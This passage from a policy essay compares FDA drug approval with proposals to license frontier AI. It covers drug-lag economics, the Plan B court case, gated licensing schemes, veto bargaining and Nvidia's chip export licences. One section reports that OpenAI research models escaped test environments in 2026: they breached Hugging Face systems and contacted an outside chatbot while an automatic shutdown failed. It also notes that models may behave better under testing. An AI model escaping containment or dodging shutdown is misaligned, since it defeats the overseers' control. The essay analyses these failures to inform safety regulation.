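The number of new active ingredients fell from an average of 42 a year before the change to 16 a year after it. Most other new drugs were new combinations of ingredients already on the market. Peltzman compared what patients saved by no longer buying useless drugs with the benefits they lost because effective drugs never appeared, and found the losses much larger. The net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on all drug spending.

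Developing a drug also became slower and more expensive. According to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, by 1976 it cost about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

A fall of more than half is unlikely to be chance, but the law may not have caused all of it. Peltzman relied on a model that fitted the market before 1962 and predicted about 41 new active ingredients a year afterwards. Even *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is very critical of the FDA, acknowledges that the prediction holds only if everything else stayed the same. It probably didn't, because thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, who might have become more cautious without any new law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries.

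Another objection is that a count gives equal weight to a breakthrough and a minor variation. Average yearly sales of a new drug in its first three years rose from about $1.7 million for drugs introduced in 1957–1961 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–1971, which suggests that many of the missing drugs were minor. But the share of total sales that came from new drugs fell from 20% to 5.5%, so not all of the missing drugs were minor.

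Comparing the United States with Britain avoids some of these problems, since British companies had access to the same science and had lived through the same disaster. Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none for that use. Critics called such delays the drug lag. But the essay also credits new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division with ending the holdup in these approvals. If a change of managers could do that, part of the lag came from how one office used its veto rather than from the veto itself.

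The 1977 Cato Institute essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* says that policymakers gave the early studies an "exceedingly chilly reception". It concedes that there is no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily, because the answer depends partly on values that people find hard to state or quantify. Newer research has at least confirmed that delay can do great harm. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, though few products are as urgent as a vaccine in a pandemic.

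### When is it worth blocking?

The simplest rule for weighing the two mistakes is to block a product when the probability of harm times the size of the harm is greater than the benefit lost by blocking it.

Suppose a new drug will save 50 lives a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance it has a hidden defect, in which case it will save nobody and kill 2,000 people before anyone notices. The expected harm from approving it now is 10% of 2,000, or 200 deaths. Refusing it permanently would give up a 90% chance of saving 500 people, an expected loss of 450 lives. This is more than the expected harm from approval, so the agency should not refuse the drug permanently.

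Suppose that a one-year trial would certainly reveal the defect. Waiting that year gives up a 90% chance of saving 50 people, or 45 expected lives, but avoids the 200 expected deaths, so the agency should make the company run the trial. With these numbers, a permanent refusal is justified only if the chance of a defect is above 20%, while a one-year delay is justified above about 2.4%. A temporary block is much easier to justify than a permanent one, as long as somebody uses the time to find out more.

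The same numbers illustrate Miller's complaint. If officials give a death from a drug they approved five times the weight of a death from a drug they held up, they will count the expected harm of approving the drug as 1,000 instead of 200. If no trial is possible, they will then refuse it permanently, leaving the public worse off by an expected 250 lives.

In real cases, the probability of harm is the hardest number to find. Nobody in 1960 could have reliably estimated the chance that a sleeping pill would cause birth defects. Requiring approval is valuable partly because it makes the company pay for the research needed to estimate such risks.

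Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, apply similar reasoning to the statistical threshold for approving a drug. A useless drug can do well in a trial by luck, and the usual threshold lets this happen 2.5% of the time. Lowering that figure without enlarging the trial means rejecting more drugs that work. In a working paper that preceded the article, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) write the expected cost of a trial in a form that simplifies to

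½ × (N·c₁·α + N·c₂·β + n·c₁ + n·γ·N·c₂)

Here N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. One half takes the drug and the other takes a placebo or an existing treatment. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a good one is β. The harms per patient from these two mistakes are c₁ and c₂. The last two terms cover the harm to patients who take a useless drug during the trial and the harm to everybody else from waiting for a good one. With the paper's value for γ, the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each half does 4% as much harm as rejecting a good drug would. The ½ comes from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not.

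Montazerhodjat and Lo measure harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every disease, using American data on the side effects of medical treatment. For c₂ they use the severity of the disease, which combines deaths and disability and takes account of the treatments that already exist. They then look for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected cost. Some of their results for the threshold are:

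| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 article gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. A patient who is likely to die soon loses little by trying a drug that may not work. By these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, so it makes little sense to call the FDA too cautious or too lax in general. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate that a conventional trial, with a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a good drug, would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and only about 17,500 patients. Such a disease would be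 both milder and rarer than almost any they studied.

These figures are more useful for showing which way to move the approval threshold than for deciding exactly where to set it. If the FDA approved more than a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, companies would have an incentive to submit weaker candidates, and the assumption that half of all candidates work would soon be wrong. The calculation also leaves out the agency's reputation, which Carpenter considers the main source of its power. Doctors might trust all approved drugs less if many of those for one disease turned out to be useless.

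### The override on emergency contraception

Officials can also use a veto for reasons that have little to do with either kind of mistake. In 2011 the manufacturer of Plan B One-Step, a pill that prevents pregnancy after unprotected sex, asked the FDA to let it sell the pill without a prescription to customers of any age. At the time, customers under 17 needed a prescription and older ones had to show proof of age at a pharmacy. The agency's scientists concluded that adolescents could understand the label and use the pill properly without a doctor's help, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed.

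On 7 December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of health and human services, ordered Hamburg in writing to refuse. She said that the company's studies did not cover every age at which a girl might use the pill, and that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11. President Obama publicly supported the decision. Five days later the FDA also rejected a citizen petition (a formal request from members of the public) for wider access to this kind of contraceptive.

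In April 2013, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Judge Edward Korman struck down the rejection of the petition as arbitrary, capricious and unreasonable. The company had not appealed the refusal it had received, and a different court would have had to hear that appeal. But the judge still examined Sebelius's order, because her reason for it had also led to the petition's rejection.

American courts usually defer to an agency's scientific judgement. They are less forgiving when it departs from its own settled policy without explanation, and here the judge could compare Sebelius's memo, sentence by sentence, with years of FDA documents:

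- Sebelius objected to missing data on the youngest girls. The FDA had told the company in writing that it did not have to recruit a minimum number of 11- to 13-year-olds.
- In 2003 outside advisers had voted 23 to 4 to make an earlier version of the pill available without a prescription or age limit, and 27 to 1 that the results of its study applied to the wider population.
- The FDA had allowed shops to sell Alli, a weight-loss drug for adults, with only a warning on the label, although teenagers might well want to buy it.

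The documents also undermined the government's defence of the rule that only pharmacies and clinics could sell the pill. Government lawyers had argued that the manufacturer proposed this limit. A 2004 letter showed that the manufacturer still believed the drug should be available without restrictions and offered a limit only after learning that the FDA was unlikely to approve it otherwise. Korman concluded that the company had not accepted the limit voluntarily. He also held that the FDA had no authority to restrict where a non-prescription drug is sold if it had found the drug safe and effective for all the women who might use it.

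One could defend Sebelius on democratic grounds. She answered to an elected president, and whether an 11-year-old should be able to buy emergency contraception is not purely a scientific question. The judge answered that the only legal test was whether customers can use a drug safely and effectively, and that Congress had assigned this decision to the FDA. Congress can change the rules, as it did in 2006 when it passed a law to put certain cold medicines behind the counter because people were using them to make methamphetamine.

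The remedy was slow despite the written record. In 2009 the same judge had found that the FDA bowed to White House pressure over the earlier version of the pill, and had sent the petition back for a fair decision. The FDA then took almost three years to reject it again. This time the judge ordered the agency to lift the restrictions within 30 days (Midpage, *Tummino v. Hamburg*). The government asked for a delay, lost on 10 May 2013 and dropped its appeal, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*. By then the effort to make these pills available without a prescription had taken more than twelve years.

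Political pressure can also push an agency to approve a product. Miller says the FDA approved a dubious female condom in the 1990s after the health secretary let it know that delay was unacceptable. An approval like that is harder to challenge than a refusal. The 1962 law lets an applicant appeal when the government refuses or withdraws approval, but a company that has received approval has no reason to go to court.

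## Can a power to block keep AI development safe on its own?

A power to block cannot keep AI development safe on its own. Its main attraction is that an overseer can stop a dangerous model without knowing what the developer should have built instead, which matters because developers know far more about their models than officials do. But an overseer that reviews only releases may act too late, and refusing a release does not repair a model that people already use or stop a developer in another country. Safety orders, public money and agreements can fill most of these gaps, which narrows the case for directing developers.

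The overseer in the earlier example worries that a model's biology answers could help someone make a pathogen. To refuse the release, it mainly has to find out whether the model gives that kind of help. To direct the company, it would also need to know what users want, what the company's engineers can build and how long the work would take. The overseer needs to know less to refuse, but the difference is limited because the error-cost rule from drug regulation also requires it to consider what the public loses from a refusal. It can, however, leave the developer to argue for the model's benefits.

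### From one licence to five gates

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) described three ways to make developers follow safety standards. The mildest was voluntary certification, which they expected to be too weak for frontier models. A stricter option was a supervisory authority that could fine developers and publish their names, but only after a violation. Licensing was the strictest, because developers would need permission beforehand. They thought licences would be justified only for the riskiest activities, and that requiring them for the AI systems of 2023 might be excessive.

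They also distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A licence to deploy resembles drug approval, and they gave several reasons why it might not be enough:

- Thieves can steal a model, or staff can leak it, before its release.
- Companies often use a model internally and have paid testers try it long before they sell it, so deployment has no clear starting point.
- A company might never release a model at all, and instead use it to invent things that it then sells.

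A licence to develop could require developers to guard against theft and to assess the risks before each new training run. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

A year later, *Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a detailed scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It covers any model whose developer plans to train it with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which was more than any model had used at the time. An imaginary Federal AI Administration oversees five phases, and a project needs its approval to move from one to the next.

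| Phase | What the developer submits | What the gate can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of computation it plans to use | Nothing, but projects above the threshold enter the process |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, predicted abilities, safeguards and data-centre security | A run in a poorly protected data centre, or one with unpredictable results |
| Training | A plan of experiments to show that the model meets the requirements for release | Final testing without an agreed standard |
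| Compliance | The results of those experiments | The release of a model that fails a requirement |
| After deployment | Evidence that it is keeping to the conditions of its certificate | Further use of a model that turns out to be unsafe |

The most unusual gate comes before training, when the developer has to predict how well the model will score on various tests at several points during the run, and explain its predictions. If it predicts that the model will solve 30 to 40% of a set of hacking problems halfway through, and the model solves 70%, the regulator may pause the run because the safeguards it approved were for a weaker model. A developer that predicts too high a score avoids this but has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need. Both mistakes are expensive, so developers have a reason to get better at forecasting what their models will be able to do.

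Early checks can also reduce the burden on developers, which is why *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run. A company that discovers a problem after months of training has to either make an expensive repair or discard the model, and it will be tempted to argue that the problem is minor.

The computation threshold keeps the regulator's workload small, but it will catch fewer of the dangerous models as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and that by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion did better on a widely used test of knowledge. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more developers.

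*Certified Safe* also claims that a regulator with the power to recall models is effectively an approval regulator, because it controls releases too. This is an overstatement, because under a recall power alone, the model stays in use until officials notice a problem and act, much as a new drug went on sale under the 1938 law if the reviewer did nothing. The FAA could ground a type of Boeing 737 in 2024 because the airlines operating the aircraft obey it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

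### Should AI regulators copy the FDA?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued for borrowing from drug regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It said that the FDA is most powerful when a product enters the market, and that the need for approval makes companies produce information that nobody else could get from them. It wanted regulators to ask both whether AI products are safe and whether they work. Testing whether they work would be harder for AI than for drugs, because a drug company names the disease it wants to treat, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

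Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was an early critic of AI licensing. He argued that making developers ask for permission would slow innovation and protect the large companies that can afford the paperwork. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the alternatives that libertarian critics prefer, including self-regulation, legal duties of care and lawsuits by people harmed by AI. They reply that these can exist alongside approval, as they do in medicine.

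The objection about large companies is serious. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established firms, and suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply. Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard than licensing when the possible harm is very large. They work best when a court can identify the victims and the company can afford to compensate them, but a company whose model helped start an epidemic could not pay for the damage.

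Although Carpenter's history of the FDA is the source of the term "gatekeeping power", he has doubts about copying the agency. He and Ezell still credit the combination of required tests and a veto with changing how companies behave. Companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. Even a profitable drug company has reason to behave well, since much of its future income depends on drugs it has yet to submit. The same should apply to AI developers, because customers soon move to newer models.

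The combination works for drugs under conditions that AI may not meet, starting with an identifiable product. A drug is a particular molecule, so thousands of patients who take it provide evidence about the same thing. An AI model can keep changing after its developer finishes it, because customers may train it further on their own data or connect it to software that lets it carry out long tasks. A regulator that treated every altered version as a new product would never finish its work, but if it ignored the changes, someone could turn an approved model into a dangerous one. The companies that make these changes may also know too little about the original model to test it properly.

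*Certified Safe* deals with this by proposing to regulate the model itself and leave the products that other companies build on it to other rules. The regulator would then have to test a model in the most dangerous form a customer could plausibly give it, not just the form the developer plans to sell.

The second difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is uncertainty about harm. Drug regulators generally know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have measured this often enough to estimate how likely a new drug is to damage it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. With AI, people may not even be able to list the possible harms.

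AI companies often rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This mostly finds problems the testers thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during tests than in ordinary use. These limits are a problem for any rule that weighs expected harms against benefits, because it needs a probability of harm that nobody has. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against basing decisions on the worst imaginable scenario, because people would respond to a disaster as it unfolded.

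Some of this uncertainty has shrunk since 2024, because models' escapes from test environments are now a familiar failure that investigators can count. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI cited at least 80 such incidents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Such counts are useful for understanding common failures, but much less so for rare and catastrophic ones.

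The third difficulty is that harm from AI can spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while a model that helps with a cyberattack or a pathogen can hurt people in countries where nobody uses it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common minimum rules across countries matter far more for AI than for drugs. Refusing to approve a model also achieves less than rejecting a drug, which usually then harms nobody, because thieves can copy an unreleased model and another laboratory can build one like it.

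Finally, an AI regulator might struggle to find out what developers are doing. More than 60,000 bank examiners work for American government agencies, and nothing similar exists for AI. The best hope is that frontier training runs need so much computing power that the owners or inspectors of large data centres would notice one. Detection would become less reliable if smaller companies learned to build dangerous models cheaply.

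Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they would begin with lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, and use them to learn what regulators should measure. Drug regulation developed this way, beginning with a 1906 law that let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not veto new ones. They also note that European drug rules, once weaker than American ones, became stricter over time, the opposite of the race to the bottom that people often fear.

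An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments would lose less by trying them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the main weakness of this gradual approach, which is that the worst harm might come first and be hard to recover from. Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after disasters that killed or injured many people, but a country may not get the chance to legislate after a comparable failure in AI.

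### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had two serious escapes in 2026, and a veto over releases would not have prevented either. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI models got out of an environment that should have kept them offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A regulator that reviewed only releases would therefore not have reviewed it.

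The second escape happened on 20 September, when another research model, still in training, found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running until an employee stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

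OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. It also decided to abandon the run and train the model again. Asking a chatbot a question probably did little harm, but a model with stronger hacking skills and the same access could have done much more harm.

It's less clear whether requiring approval before training would have prevented the September escape. *Certified Safe* would have had the regulator check OpenAI's safeguards before the run began, and a good inspector might have found the gap. But OpenAI's own engineers had missed it, and they knew the system better than an inspector would. Monitoring and the ability to stop a run already in progress ended the escape. An overseer would therefore need the authority to stop runs in progress, and would need information quickly enough to use it. This is still a power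 to block, since the overseer would not be choosing what the company trains next.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. The eventual goal is a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In October, the company also said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

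### A company's own gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave as intended. Teams of its own models repeatedly try to break out of the isolated environment so engineers can find the gaps first.

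The move from research to use by employees may be the most important of these steps, and a regulator that watched only public releases would miss it. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model at this stage can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before employees can use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

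These tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This supports approving a model in small steps that the overseer can reverse, because a single yes or no before any use would have had to rely on the tests that missed the failures.

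OpenAI's system for stopping its research models, Control Room, addresses the failure in September. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If the system itself fails, frontier research models stop producing output. Congress changed the default for new drugs in the same way in 1962.

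The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. If Control Room had been working in September, and staff had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the model could still have been active for almost 19 minutes after the escape began. Detecting the escape and getting a person to look at the alert would have taken nearly all of that time, so faster monitoring would now help much more than a faster stop.

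OpenAI has also used its gates to delay products, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is good evidence that an internal veto can work. But the company both proposes products and decides whether to block them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, which leadership can accept or reject under the supervision of a board committee. Those leaders also have to worry about revenue and competitors.

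*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that other companies have made similar commitments to halt development if worrying abilities appear before suitable protections are ready. A public overseer with a power to block could turn these promises into duties. It could also use the companies' own monitoring and stop systems, if it could check that they worked, which would be much quicker than sending inspectors to a data centre.

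### What a refusal cannot do

Even a veto that covered training, internal use and release would leave some safety work undone. It could not get flaws repaired, produce safety research, control foreign developers, retrieve published models or supply defenders with the tools they need. Whether the government needs a power to direct for any of this depends on what else it can do.

Recalling a flawed model takes it away from everyone who relies on it, though most of them would probably rather have it repaired. A safety order to repair it would usually be enough. Courts can issue such orders too, and California's lawsuit asks for one that would require OpenAI to add safeguards.

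The difficulty is making sure that the developer complies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An AI overseer would therefore need deadlines and fines as well as the authority to give orders. There are also some flaws that the AI developer can't fix. If a model reveals a weakness in a hospital's record system, the maker of that system has to repair it.

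A veto produces some safety research, because developers will study whatever they must prove to get approval. They have less reason to study problems that affect the whole industry, or to share what they learn with competitors. Public money can pay for this work. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments fund research on the risks of frontier models and give academics access to computing power, and *Certified Safe* lists better tests among the most urgent needs.

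Researchers may also need access to the models, which an overseer could require as a condition of approval. Ordering a company to use a fifth of its computing power on a research programme that officials designed would be closer to directing, because officials would be choosing part of what the company builds. Such an order would be hard to justify while grants and access could achieve the same thing.

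Foreign developers are harder to control. A veto over domestic sales applies to a foreign company that wants to sell in the country, just as the FDA's veto applies to foreign drug companies. But it doesn't stop the company from training a model at home or selling it elsewhere, and each such model changes the status quo that a domestic veto can preserve. Directing domestic developers would not help much either, because the foreign model would still exist even if a government ordered its own companies to build more capable models faster.

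An agreement between governments is the only one of these tools that could reduce the danger at its source. Carpenter and Ezell think it would need common minimum rules and a way to monitor development in each country. Frontier training runs are large enough to make monitoring possible, though a government that wanted to cheat could still try to hide one. If governments can't agree, their remaining option is to prepare for models they don't control.

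Published weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, released for anyone to download and run. Once they have spread, the developer no longer controls the copies, so neither a recall nor a safety order can bring them back. At that point, a power to direct the developer is no more useful than a power to block. An agreement could at best get large websites to stop offering the weights, which would slow the spread. The time to act is therefore before publication, which is one of the strongest reasons for having a veto.

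After publication, a government can still make the model's dangerous abilities less useful. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies that make custom DNA should check whether customers are asking for dangerous sequences. A safety order to those companies, or public money to pay for the checks, would help against every biology model, including stolen and foreign ones.

The best case for a power to direct is equipping defenders. An overseer that blocks the release of a model with strong hacking skills keeps it from attackers, but also from people who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Developers may solve this problem themselves. 日本時事新聞 describes two OpenAI programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, that offer stronger abilities only to experts who pass a check.

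An overseer could permit releases of this kind to any customer that meets published security conditions, without choosing the customers. If hospitals and water companies could not afford the model, the government could pay for their access. The developer could still turn down the contract, so the government would not be directing it.

Neither blocking a model nor issuing a safety order helps if the developer refuses to sell. Suppose attackers have begun to exploit a weakness in the software that controls water systems, and only one company's model can find it. The company refuses to serve water utilities because it does not want the legal risk. Blocking the model would make things worse, a safety order would not give anyone access, and a rival might need months to build a substitute. To protect the water supply in time, someone would have to order the company to provide the model to those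 utilities for that purpose.

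## How does a power to block become a power to direct?

A power to block becomes a power to direct when the overseer can trade permission for something it has no authority to order. For example, an overseer that can only block cannot order a company to serve water utilities, but it can block the company's next model until the company agrees to serve them.

Roman politicians knew this tactic. A tribune could put a law to the people's vote, but he could not tell the consuls or the treasury what to do. He could only forbid other officials from acting. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed a law to take public land from rich holders who had more than the legal limit and share it among poor citizens. The landowners turned to another tribune, Marcus Octavius, who vetoed the law. Plutarch explains that a single tribune's veto prevailed over the majority.

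According to Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus*, written more than two centuries later, Gracchus responded by banning all public business by other magistrates until the people had voted on his law. He sealed the temple of Saturn so that officials could not move money into or out of the treasury there, and announced penalties for any praetor (a senior magistrate) who disobeyed. He stopped this business to get a vote, though none of it had much to do with land.

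The shutdown did not work on its own. According to the history of Rome on Ellopos, the government put up with it because the year would soon be over. When Gracchus called a second vote, Octavius vetoed the law again. Gracchus then asked the people to remove Octavius from office. Plutarch, in *Life of Tiberius Gracchus, 12*, describes him stopping the count one tribe short of a majority to beg his colleague to give way. Octavius refused and lost his post, and the land law passed. But ordinary citizens as well as nobles disliked the removal because they thought it degraded the tribunate. A similar blockade would put much more pressure on an AI developer with rivals close behind, because it usually can't wait as Gracchus's opponents could.

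An overseer can turn a power to block into a power to direct by attaching conditions to its approval, approving some applicants and not others, delaying its decision, or informally telling a company to expect a refusal. Officials often combine these methods.

### Conditional approval

In the example with a scale from 0 to 10, the default is 2, the developer wants 9 and the regulator wants 5. The developer offered 8 because the regulator would accept anything up to that point. Suppose the regulator now announces that it will refuse everything except 5, and the developer believes it. The developer can have 5, which is 4 points from its ideal, or 2, which is 7 points away, so it offers 5. The regulator has only a veto, but it gets the outcome it would have chosen if it could direct.

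This works only if the developer prefers the regulator's demand to the default. A regulator that wanted 1 could not get it this way, because the developer would rather drop the project. If the regulator had a power to direct, it could order the developer to build what it wanted.

The regulator can also ask for something that has nothing to do with the model, such as money or a factory in a particular town. The developer gains 3 points by moving from 2 to 5, so it would accept any extra demand that leaves it less than 3 points worse off. It gains 6 points by moving from 2 to 8. A regulator that cares more about the extra demand than about safety can therefore demand more in return for approving the riskier model, which gives it a reason to approve that one.

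### Why would a developer believe the threat?

The developer might doubt the regulator's threat and offer 6. The regulator would end up 1 point from its ideal if it accepted and 3 points away if it refused, so carrying out the threat would leave it 2 points worse off. If this were the only model the regulator would ever review, it would probably accept, and a developer that expected this would never offer 5.

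A regulator that reviews many models has more reason to hold out. Suppose that refusing 6 once would convince every later developer to offer 5. The regulator would lose 2 points now and gain 1 point on each later model, so it would come out ahead after three more models.

Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) uses this kind of reasoning to explain how American presidents get concessions from Congress. In one of his models, a president vetoes bills partly to change what Congress believes about which bills he will accept. According to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's reading notes on the book, presidents vetoed 20% of landmark bills when the other party controlled Congress. When Congress passed a vetoed bill again, it made some concession 80% of the time. Concessions can be partial, so presidents may often have ended up somewhere between 5 and 8.

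A veto threat can work even when no veto follows. *Veto Bargaining* treats this as a puzzle because a threat is only words. Ingberman and Yao's explanation is that breaking a public promise hurts a president politically, so the threat commits him. Matthews's is that the threat helps Congress work out what the president will accept. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann compared the two explanations in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, using 443 episodes of bargaining between 1946 and 1992, and the evidence favoured Matthews's. If the same is true of regulators, a stern announcement will do less to commit them than a record of refusals.

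A reputation can also lose its value. *Presidential Reputation and the Veto* describes a possible "honeymoon period", in which the legislature is accommodating before the president's influence declines. An official about to leave office has few later decisions in which a tough reputation could help. A law that forbids approving anything above 5 would be a firmer commitment, and it would also prevent officials from trading exceptions for favours.

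### Selective approval

Refusing to let one company release a model can put more pressure on it than refusing the whole industry. Suppose two developers have equally safe models. If both release them, each earns $50 million. If neither can, each earns $30 million from its older models. If only one can, the other loses all its customers and earns nothing. Refusing both therefore costs each company $20 million, while refusing only one costs that company $50 million. Each would concede a lot to avoid being the only one refused.

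An overseer can choose a developer's customers by using this pressure or by approving them one by one. Choosing among customers is sometimes part of a legitimate safety decision, as when a licensing office has good evidence that one foreign buyer would pass chips to an army and another would not. But the overseer starts to direct the developer when two buyers meet the same safety conditions and it lets only one buy.

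### Delay

Delay lets an overseer put pressure on a company without refusing anything. Suppose a developer can earn $5 million a week from a new model for the next 20 weeks, until a rival catches up. A ten-week review would cost it $50 million, so it would be better off accepting a condition that costs $40 million if that ended the review at once. The overseer would not have to make a decision the company could appeal or give reasons a judge could examine. Delay has this effect only where a product cannot be sold until the overseer approves it, as has been the case for new drugs in the United States since 1962.

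Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, warns investors in a quarterly report that officials may not decide on a licence "before significant business opportunities evaporate". It faces delays from two governments. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 of its H200 chips were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Beijing wants China to depend less on American technology, and holding up the imports pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips, even if no official orders them to buy any.

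### Threats that nobody writes down

An official can also tell a company, in a meeting or a phone call, what would make approval easier. The company may then change its plans before it applies, much as drug companies do when they expect the FDA to refuse. Without a published standard, a company that tries to guess what officials want may give up more than they would have demanded.

Unwritten threats are also hard to challenge, because a phone call, unlike the order on emergency contraception, may leave a judge with no documents to compare. But the lack of a document can also weaken the demand, since the company may decide it does not have to obey.

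### Licences to sell chips to China

The US government can lawfully stop exports of advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to license these exports and can refuse on national security grounds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, one of its less powerful AI chips, to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Its competitor AMD lost sales of a similar chip.

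In August 2025 President Trump agreed to allow the sales in return for a share of the revenue. According to Fortune (2025), he first wanted 20% from Nvidia and settled for 15%. Nvidia wrote in its filing that officials "expressed an expectation" of 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* quotes the response that no payment was necessary without "a true regulatory document".

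In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that the demand was illegal. Export control law forbids any fee in connection with an export licence application. A charge meant to raise general revenue is also a tax, which Congress must authorise, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government's best answer to the ban on export taxes was that the H20 may not have counted as an American export, because it travelled to China from Taiwan, where a contractor makes it.

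The demand is also hard to defend as a security measure. Trump called the H20 obsolete. If that made it harmless, there was little reason to ban it, and if it was still dangerous, paying the Treasury 15% would not make it safer. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune that easing export controls for revenue risked national security and amounted to cutting the defence budget.

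For the more powerful H200, the government put the payment in writing but moved it to a different stage. It works as follows:

1. Nvidia's contractor makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. The export licence requires an inspection in the United States before the chips go to China.
3. Bringing them into the United States triggers a 25% import duty.
4. Nvidia sends the chips on to China and cannot get the duty back.

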